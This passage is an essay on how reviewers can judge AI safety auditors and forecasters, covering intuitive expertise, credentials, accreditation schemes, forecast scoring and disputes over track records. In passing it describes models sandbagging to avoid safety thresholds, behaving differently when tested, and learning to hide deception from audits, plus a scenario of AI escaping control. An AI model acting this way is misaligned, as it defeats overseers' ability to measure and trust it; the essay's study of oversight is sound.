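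"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

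This kind of recognition is reliable only if the environment contains regular patterns and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. Sick babies show early signs, and a nurse soon finds out whether she was right. A stock trader also gets prompt feedback but has little to learn from it, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could reliably predict it.

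People can feel certain of their judgments even when these conditions are not met. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about individual candidates. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from experience or from a mental shortcut, so a reviewer can learn little about a model from an auditor's confidence in it.

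Prompt feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of task. They found skill in physicists and others who deal with stable things, but little in clinical psychologists and others who predict behaviour. He listed astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and grain inspectors among the professions with real expertise. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Experts did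 well on tasks that were more predictable and repetitive, could be broken into parts, and came with feedback.

An AI model belongs partly on each side. Its internal settings stay fixed between updates, so an auditor can run the same test on it a thousand times, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. But the auditor usually wants to predict behaviour, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

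Nurses, physicians and financial auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor who is good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may do much worse with signs of fraud. Success in the first task can make the auditor overconfident in the second. Observers find it as hard as the auditor does to see where the skill ends.

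All this applies to intuitive judgements, made without explicit reasoning. If an auditor sets out a calculation, others can check it without trusting the auditor's intuition. But deferring to an auditor means trusting them beyond the reasons they state, and to decide whether to do that, a reviewer needs to know what the auditor's experience has taught them.

### Four tasks in AI safety

Measuring what a model can do gives an evaluator fairly good conditions for learning. Someone who sets a model 200 programming problems knows the score the same day, and can change the instructions and see how the score changes. If the evaluator underestimates the model, another team may get better results from it and expose the mistake. But an evaluator could miss other sources of error for years. Brundage and colleagues point out that a test may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure, and that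 a model may "sandbag", or deliberately underperform to avoid triggering a safety threshold.

Security testers often get even clearer feedback, because an attack either gets into the system or fails. But a tester who finds nothing learns only that those attempts failed. If they missed a weakness, they may not find out until someone else discovers it years later, or they may never find out because a criminal uses it secretly. So a tester's experience is a better reason to believe them when they report a weakness than when they report that there are none.

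Auditors get almost no natural feedback on whether they have correctly ruled out hidden misaligned aims. An auditor may have examined dozens of models, but nobody can say which of those that passed had such an aim. The feedback that does arrive may be misleading. Suppose a test reveals that a model deceives its users, and the developers train it until it passes. They may have removed the tendency, or they may have taught the model to hide it from that test. The auditor sees a pass either way, and after 20 such models may feel that the method has worked 20 times. Blind tests on models with planted flaws can supply some of the missing feedback, but they are recent, so few auditors can have long experience with them.

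When the available cues are weak, a fixed rule often does better than an experienced person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical rules beat clinicians' judgement in 63, performed about equally in 65 and did worse in 8. Much of the advantage came from consistency, because people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. A company can't replace its auditors' impressions with such a rule, because building one takes a reliable measure of the outcome and a large set of similar cases, and nobody has these for naturally occurring hidden aims.

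People also learn little from predicting AI development several years ahead. Kahneman and Klein think that long-term political events have practically no regularities for a forecaster to learn. AI progress may be steadier than politics over a year or two, but a forecast of when AI will transform the economy also depends on laws, wars and investors. A strategist who made a five-year forecast, waited for the result and then made another would get only eight results in a 40-year career. Scored forecasts on shorter questions would provide faster feedback. Without them, a strategist's long experience gives a reviewer little reason to adopt the dates the strategist predicts.

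### Does status predict accuracy?

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the people a profession regards as experts give more accurate answers. Its researchers held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, veterinary science and ecology, from relative beginners to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and one another to do on factual questions about the subject. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating the others gave them. Each group then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers knew, discussed them and answered again. The researchers scored each participant's best guesses by their average distance from the truth.

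People agreed closely about who the experts were. Participants' ratings of themselves correlated with others' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one), even in workshops where most participants did not know each other and had only about a minute's introduction. Status also rose with years of experience in every workshop, and less consistently with publications and qualifications.

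Status was much less closely related to accuracy. In the last two columns below, a positive figure means that people with higher status were more accurate.

| Workshop | People | Status and years of experience | Status and accuracy before discussion | Status and accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
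| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the 12 correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant, but the groups were too small for this to show that status is worthless. Among 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. Combining the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation of about 0.19 in each round, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 0.37. If 0.19 is right and both measures are normally distributed, choosing the higher-status of two experts would pick the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because a handful of questions measures accuracy only crudely.

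Burgman and colleagues conclude that publications and years of experience are also unreliable predictors of accuracy. They did not report how either correlated with accuracy, so this conclusion rests on the link between these credentials and status. They also found that in every workshop but one, a group's average answer after discussion was about as good as its highest-status member's answer, or better. In the remaining workshop, the highest-status member did slightly better.

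*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports broadly similar results from a later exercise, in which 76 participants answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers found no clear differences in performance between professors or doctors and people without those titles, between universities and government, or between age groups. The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But the researchers made at least 21 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one difference like this on average.

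Neither exercise tested AI auditors, and the results may not apply to tasks with better feedback. Weather forecasters improve with experience, as Burgman and colleagues note, because events soon show whether each forecast was right. The studies give most reason for caution when a company relies on a senior person's estimate of something that person has rarely been able to check.

### Which credentials bear on AI safety

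A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how models learn and can run experiments on them, but it may not have included any study of how AI might escape human control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

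The survey shows that a reviewer cannot assume that a machine-learning researcher who dismisses a danger has considered the argument for it and found a flaw. The reviewer can check by asking the researcher to state the argument. The survey does not establish that the concerned experts are right. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about the dangers, and people who share a vocabulary can also share a mistake. Some of the other experts may have thought about the same idea without knowing its name.

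Credentials are even less help when people with equally strong ones disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports experts' rough personal guesses at p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun puts it at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and Roman Yampolskiy at close to 100%. The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio. A reviewer who went by credentials alone would have to weight LeCun and Hinton equally and would arrive at 25%, which neither of them believes.

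The forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* asks how much weight the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on AI risks should carry. The author thinks their 30 or 40 years in the field entitle them to as much weight as other deep learning experts, but not as much as the people who build the latest models. They deserve some extra credit for backing neural networks when most researchers favoured other approaches, and for persisting through the lean years from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. But they chose neural networks largely because these resembled the brain, and the author thinks the networks probably succeeded for a different reason, the richness of their internal representations. Like nearly everyone else, the pioneers also failed to foresee the recent acceleration in AI. The author concludes that they should count for more than most other sources, but that no individual's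 view of these risks should count for very much.

One reader objected that the pioneers imitated the brain because it is so capable, and that its abilities may depend on rich representations too. If so, their reasons were better than the post suggests. Still, backing neural networks was close to a single correct prediction, and when many people in a field back different approaches, someone will have backed the one that succeeds. The pioneers have had excellent feedback on whether a network learns a task, but almost none on what happens when a system becomes more capable than the people who control it.

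Published safety research is more relevant than a general doctorate because it shows that someone has worked on the problem and that others have had a chance to criticize the work. Its value to a reviewer depends on the question it addressed. A paper on finding planted flaws shows some skill at finding flaws, but even a well-argued paper proposing a theory of hidden aims may give no evidence that its author can find one.

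Years at an AI laboratory can provide knowledge that no outsider has, such as how earlier models failed in training and which tests the staff privately distrust. A reviewer will learn more by asking what someone did in those years than by counting them. An employee who repeatedly estimated a model's abilities before the results came in has had much more feedback on their judgment than one who spent the same period writing risk assessments that no event could contradict.

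Some security certificates require a demonstration of skill. To become an Offensive Security Certified Professional, for example, a candidate has to break into a set of computers within about a day. Passing is good evidence that someone can find weaknesses in ordinary computer systems, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether an AI model is hiding something. Certificates in financial or information-systems auditing show that someone knows how to gather evidence and keep records, which helps outsiders follow the audit. They do not show that the methods used on the model would have found a flaw.

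### What the reviewer needs to know

If credentials reveal so little, the reviewer has to discuss the work itself with the person who did it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described the knowledge this takes. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's language to discuss the work with practitioners as they discuss it among themselves, without being able to do it.

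Collins acquired this fluency himself by spending decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

Collins and Evans argue that reading does not provide this kind of expertise, because papers leave out much of what practitioners know. Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection, kept publishing claims to have found the waves long after most physicists had stopped taking them seriously. An outsider who read only the journals might have thought physicists were still debating his claims. Similarly, someone who knows AI safety only through its papers may not know that the people who run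 a well-known test have stopped trusting it.

Interactional expertise is a reasonable standard for an outside reviewer. A reviewer who meets it can't necessarily run the audit, but knows far more than the laypeople in Levy's sceptical argument. They can ask an auditor why one method replaced another, follow the answer, and notice when the auditor evades the question. A company or regulator could test for this expertise in much the same way Collins was tested, by giving the same risk report to a prospective reviewer and an experienced auditor, collecting the questions each would ask, and seeing whether other auditors could tell which questions came from the auditor.

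The test would measure only fluency. Collins had shown that he could talk like a physicist, but the judges did not test whether he could spot a faulty detector. He had also learned the language from the people he was studying, and someone who learns that way may absorb their assumptions. Passing as an auditor in conversation is far too low a standard for the auditors themselves, because the company relies on them to find flaws.

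### Accreditation of AI auditors

Several bodies are developing formal credentials for AI auditors, or rules about who may act as one. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics, processes and expertise of auditing in finance or healthcare. An examination can show that a candidate knows the accepted methods of AI auditing, but it may not be clear that those methods work.

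Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. The lowest tier would certify basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, information security or alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This fits what Kahneman and Klein found about fractionated expertise, since a certificate in one speciality would not imply skill in another. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their certified staff and quality management systems. People without certificates could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, which would let the field train newcomers and draw on academic researchers.

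They also want governments to set up a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been one of the largest accounting firms in the world, so the problem was not a lack of credentials. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Of the current proposals, this comes closest to checking whether an auditor's conclusions are correct.

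California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits required by state law, and members of the public could report misconduct. The bill also includes conflict-of-interest rules. To enrol, auditors would pay a fee and provide information about themselves and their services, but they would not have to pass a test of skill. The register would therefore make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but enrolment would not be evidence of competence.

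ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, requires organisations that certify companies' AI management systems to use auditors who are competent in both AI and auditing. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company governs its use of AI. The audits examine whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, so a company could pass and still release a model with a hidden flaw that its procedures did not detect.

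The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for external evaluators of the most capable models to have expertise in the relevant risk and experience evaluating models, and to protect confidential information. For evaluation teams in general, its suggested qualifications include a relevant doctorate, recognised publications or three years of applied experience. These resemble the measures that Burgman and colleagues judged to be unreliable guides to accuracy. Another suggested qualification is having developed a widely used evaluation method, which is better evidence of relevant skill, though a method can become popular before anyone knows how many flaws it misses.

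The EU's AI Act provides for another group of assessors, called notified bodies. Verma and colleagues describe them as independent organisations, designated by member states, that check whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. The bodies review documents and risk management and may test the system. Designation certifies that a body is fit to assess compliance, but again does not show that its past verdicts were correct.

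Brundage and colleagues suggest one numerical measure of audit quality, which is how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The measure helps expose careless work, but auditors can agree often and still detect few flaws. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, and auditors wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. Two auditors who each catch 20% of the flawed models, independently of each other, reach the same verdict on about 88% of all the models. Two who each catch 60% agree slightly less, on about 87%, because the weaker pair more often both pass the same flawed model.

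Statisticians can correct for the agreement that chance would produce. On one common scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the weak pair score 0.03 and the stronger pair 0.29. This ranks the pairs correctly only because the auditors' mistakes are independent. Two auditors who learned the same methods on the same accredited course might flag the same models and score 1, while each caught only 20% of the flaws. Testing them on models whose flaws the examiners already knew would reveal how many they missed, but none of these schemes requires such a test to become an auditor.

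## Track records of forecasts

Forecasts can show whether a person's past judgements were correct, which certificates rarely do, because events eventually prove a forecast right or wrong. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best guide a layperson has. Strategists at AI companies make forecasts as part of their job, and auditors make them whenever they predict how a model will behave after release. To use these predictions, a reviewer has to score them, allow for luck, and ask whether success on past questions is a reason to trust the person on the present one.

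### Scoring a forecast

A reviewer can score a forecast only if it is resolvable, meaning that people who disagree about AI would still agree, on a stated date, whether the event had happened. For example, "Attackers will keep finding ways round the filter" is too vague, but "By 31 December, someone outside the company will publish a prompt that defeats this filter in more than half of 100 attempts" is resolvable. It is easier to resolve if the forecaster says in advance who will run the attempts.

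The forecaster then states a probability. The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80%, the possible scores are:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

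The reviewer averages these scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

A good average score reflects two abilities. One is calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often the events happen. The other is telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people each forecast the same 100 events, and 50 of the events happen.

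| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.250 |
| Careful | 90% for 50, 10% for 50 | 45 of 50, 5 of 50 | 0.090 |
| Overconfident | 99% for 50, 1% for 50 | 45 of 50, 5 of 50 | 0.098 |

The undecided forecaster has perfect calibration, but their forecasts don't help predict which events will happen. The overconfident forecaster separates the events as well as the careful one does, and scores almost as well, but the events they call 1% likely happen 10% of the time. If a company will release a model only when the chance of a serious flaw is below 5%, that error could reverse the decision. A reviewer should check calibration separately from the average score. With enough past forecasts to measure the error, the reviewer can also correct for it by reading this forecaster's "1%" as 10%.

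A score means little without a baseline. If only a tenth of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09, so a strategist who scores 0.12 on the same list has done worse than a person who knew only the average. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, compared tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts with simple statistical rules that extended recent trends, and the rules did better. AI has had strong trends for years, so a strategist who correctly predicted higher test scores every quarter may have only extended the trend. The reviewer should work out what score that method alone would have earned.

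### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose one forecaster is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and another about 70%, and each answers a separate set. A reviewer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and will accept a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. Each forecaster then has to answer about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

questions. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With only 20 questions each, the weaker forecaster would come out ahead about 18% of the time and tie about another 11%.

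The reviewer needs fewer questions if both people answer the same ones and tend to miss the same ones. If only the better forecaster is right on 12% of the questions and only the weaker one is right on 2%, about 110 questions are enough. But the formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about next year's AI test scores might all depend on whether a single new training method works, and would then provide little more evidence than one question.

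Few people in AI safety have close to 290 resolved forecasts on record. For most of them, a reviewer can detect gross errors, such as repeatedly giving near-zero probabilities to events that then happen, but can't reliably tell which of two competent people forecasts better.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A reviewer can create a small track record in an afternoon instead of waiting for one to build up. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model to do this for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Analysts ask each expert a set of calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

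Over many questions, about 90% of the true values should fall between a calibrated expert's low and high figures. For each expert, the analysts calculate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. They multiply this probability, called the expert's statistical accuracy, by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can capture the true values by giving enormous ranges. The product determines how much weight the expert's answers get on the question the analysts actually care about. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

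The weights can be very unequal. Suppose an expert gives low, middle and high figures for ten quantities. One true value falls below the low figure, four fall between the low and middle figures, and five fall between the middle and high figures. The expert's statistical accuracy is about 0.68. A colleague with three true values below the low figures, two above the high figures and five in between has a statistical accuracy of about 0.014. Even if the colleague gets 1.6 times as much credit for narrow ranges, the first expert receives about 97% of their combined weight.

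In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies that professionals had carried out since 2006. They repeatedly set the experts' weights using 80% of a study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination did better than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

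The main criticism is that success on the calibration questions may not carry over to the question of interest. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that the method's supporters had mostly tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which makes any method look better than it is. Colson and Cooke partly answered this by testing on held-back questions, but they measured success by the same product of accuracy and narrowness that the method uses to choose its experts. When they measured the two separately, the weighted combination had about twice the narrowness of the equally weighted one but only about 75% of its statistical accuracy. That trade may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but a reviewer who is mainly worried about being surprised by a dangerous model may prefer the wider ranges.

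The held-back questions also came from the same list as the others. Nobody has shown that an expert who gives good ranges for next month's test scores will give good ones for the harm a new model might do. For AI, the method is probably most useful for exposing experts whose ranges are far too narrow. Such experts seem to be common. In the same 33 studies, roughly seven in ten experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

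### How well people have forecast AI

The largest comparison of specialists and general forecasters on AI began as a tournament about catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tetlock, recruited specialists in AI and other risks, along with superforecasters, people who had done outstandingly well in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups forecast short-term events and the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

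By 2025, enough of the short-term questions had resolved for the institute to score them. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI. On four questions about AI's performance in mathematics and other tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. One of the four was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, and it happened that summer.

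The institute found no meaningful relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so a reviewer can't settle the disagreement over extinction by siding with the more accurate forecasters. The specialists' smaller errors on AI progress don't settle it either, because all four questions tested only how quickly AI would improve. Anyone who expected rapid improvement would have done well on them, whatever they thought about its dangers.

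The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. To meet the institute's demanding standard, AI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a group of superforecasters. The institute has concluded from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This gives a reviewer some reason to think these dates are too late, but the test results don't show by how many years.

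Some forecasts of much faster progress have also been graded. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then escape human control. In 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events. It judged that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most other predictions were roughly on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years.

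The predictions were unusually specific for the field, and the group deserves credit for publishing the shortfall. But the group also chose how to grade its own predictions. The scenario describes a single path without probabilities, so a reviewer cannot calculate a Brier score or tell whether the group was overconfident. 2025 was also the least dramatic part of the scenario, and being nearly right about it is evidence about the speed of AI progress but very little evidence about whether AI will escape control.

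### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Most arguments about track records in AI safety concern people who never kept a scored list of their forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who did much to develop the case that AI could kill everyone, now regards that outcome as nearly certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He offered six examples from Yudkowsky's track record.

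Two of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts were fairly clearly wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

Three examples concerned arguments that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had trusted too much. In the best known, from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with some deep insights and little computing power creating an AI that rewrote itself and soon transformed the world. Garfinkel argued that progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better, though he added that Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead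 end. His last example was that Yudkowsky had not, as far as he knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. But he thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often pointed to his own successes and many readers already thought very highly of him. Critics objected that the clear misses were more than 20 years old, that Yudkowsky had disowned his writing from that period, and that specialists still disagree about the rest. One defender said even the old forecast of AI by 2020 was closer to the truth than the near-zero chance almost everyone else would have given to AI arriving in the 2020s.

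In his 2001 forecast, Yudkowsky gave a range of dates and called it a guess, but he stated no probability, so his score depends on how the reader interprets him. If he meant that the range was 90% likely to contain the date, his Brier score is 0.81. If he meant 70%, it is 0.49, and if he meant 50%, it is 0.25, the same as for someone who claimed to know nothing. His critics and defenders can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same sentence about whether he was overconfident.

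Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the method in a reply to Garfinkel's post. He argued that most people with no embarrassing predictions have none because they never made big claims, and that for someone who opens up a new subject, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also pointed out that some people state the view their own arguments lead to, while others first adjust it towards what everybody else thinks. Adjusting produces better scores, but readers who defer only to people who adjust end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo would discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight.

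Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, gave the example of work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases. That work matters in only one possible future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, but it keeps more than half its value if the chance is below 50%. A funder dividing money between the two causes therefore has to choose a probability.

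Ngo's point is a good one about whom to read, but other people act on the probabilities that a company's strategist supplies. His proposed discount would work like the correction for the overconfident forecaster in the table, and it also needs a fair sample of resolved forecasts large enough to measure the overconfidence. Six selected examples can show that someone has made serious mistakes of a certain kind, but not how often. Nor can they show whether colleagues did any better, because nobody had gone through the colleagues' old writing in the same way. Garfinkel later conceded that his comparison with other researchers had too little support and that he should have explained how he chose the examples, but he still thought they showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

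### Has the AI safety community been right?

In 2026 some people argued that the AI safety community as a whole has been right a lot. In 2015 a small group thought AI might improve quickly and change the world, while most computer scientists, banks and insurers showed no sign of preparing for it. The group was right to take the possibility seriously. Its members have also done well over shorter periods. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made forecasts about AI in 2025 that proved very accurate, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. People who make this argument conclude that others should listen when the group makes another strange-sounding prediction, even if they start out extremely sceptical of it.

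Sceptics replied that films had made dangerous AI a familiar idea decades earlier, and that nobody had shown the group's safety work changed how AI developed. Companies might have done much of that work anyway to make their products reliable. A supporter answered that AI has not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a reasonable defence of the researchers, but it also means they have no record yet of preventing disasters.

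The argument supports the modest conclusion that a person who dismissed the idea of transformative AI in 2015 should be slower to dismiss the next claim from the people who took it seriously. It gives much less reason to adopt any particular probability of catastrophe, because the group's members shared an openness to the possibility of transformative AI in 2015 but disagreed about the details, as they still do. Anyone making the argument also has to explain their choice of group, because defining the community by the people who turned out to matter leaves out others who were just as excited about the future and got it wrong.

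Predictions by people who expect little from AI need the same care. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu examines the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, after first disclosing his own past positions. In 2022, Luu had reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Checking the reasoning matters because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. If a strategist correctly predicts that a model will be late but blames a chip shortage when the real cause is a failed safety test, the prediction doesn't show any insight into safety tests.

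### Reading someone else's record

Huang's *Track Records* describes two obstacles that philosophers usually see to judging experts by their past beliefs. A novice has little access to those beliefs, since experts publish only some of them, and could not tell which were correct. An outside reviewer of an AI company mostly lacks access to the relevant predictions, because they are in internal messages and meetings.

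Seeing only part of an expert's track record can make them look more or less reliable than they are. People remember and repeat their successes, while nobody has a reason to bring up a forgotten miss. But Huang notes that a leading scientist may have a poor record because they attempt only very hard questions, and that experts may speak publicly mostly about what is still in dispute.

Vague wording also makes forecasts harder to judge. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's ratings of "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" in its risk report have the same problem unless the company states what range of probabilities each phrase covers.

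A large field of forecasters will also produce some impressive records by luck. Suppose 1,000 people make yes-or-no forecasts. Ten of them are right 90% of the time, and the other 990 guess at random. After five questions, about 6 of the skilled people and 31 of the guessers will have perfect records, so someone with a perfect record is probably a guesser. After ten questions, three or four skilled people and about one guesser will still have perfect records. A reviewer who hears that a strategist correctly predicted the last five developments in AI should ask how many other people were making predictions at the time.

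### When early luck attracts followers

Huang found in a computer simulation that publishing complete and accurate records can make matters worse. Her simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin, updates their opinion with varying amounts of error, and receives a score for how well they had predicted the toss. They can all see each other's average scores. In one version of the model, the scientists only rank each other. In the other, they also move their opinions towards those of the people with the best records, some listening to half the community and others to as few as 5%.

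Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the top performers ended up with less accurate opinions than those who ignored everyone. Prestige also became a much poorer guide to who was right. In the first few rounds, some scientists had excellent scores by luck, and others adopted their mistakes. Later scores were more informative, but by then the scientists' opinions had converged, so it was hard to tell them apart by their scores. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who believes the chance is 70% and someone who believes it is 72% would have to predict the same 16,000 or so tosses before a reviewer could reliably tell who was more accurate.

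Waiting helped most, and scientists who ignored each other's opinions until they had seen 50 tosses became much more accurate once they started listening. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less, because some then listened to people with poor records. Huang contrasts her result with a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to trust and see only the results of those they have consulted. In that model, the most reliable people end up studying the world directly and the others learn from them. So public records don't always do harm, and their effect depends a lot on how quickly people act on them.

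Real research differs from tossing a coin, and Huang does not claim to have shown that this has happened in any actual field. But the conditions for it exist in AI safety, where a few people became famous for early predictions, a small community reads them closely, and few questions have been resolved. If several strategists at a company make similar forecasts, a reviewer needs to know what each of them thought before hearing the others.

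### Warnings and the move from progress to safety

Some forecasts change the event they describe. Suppose an auditor says there is a 60% chance that users will trick a model into helping with a cyberattack within a month of its release. The company adds a filter in response, and no such attack occurs. The auditor's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36, while a colleague who had said 5% scores 0.0025. If this happened repeatedly over several years, the first auditor would have a worse average score than the colleague, even though the first auditor's warnings were more useful.

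The auditor can avoid this by making two forecasts, such as 60% if the company releases the model as it is and 10% if it adds the filter. The reviewer scores only the forecast whose condition came true. This protects the auditor from an unfair penalty, but if the company adds the filter, the 60% forecast goes untested. A company that always acts on warnings therefore can't learn from its releases which warnings were exaggerated, though it can sometimes find out by trying the attack on an unprotected copy of the model in a sealed environment.

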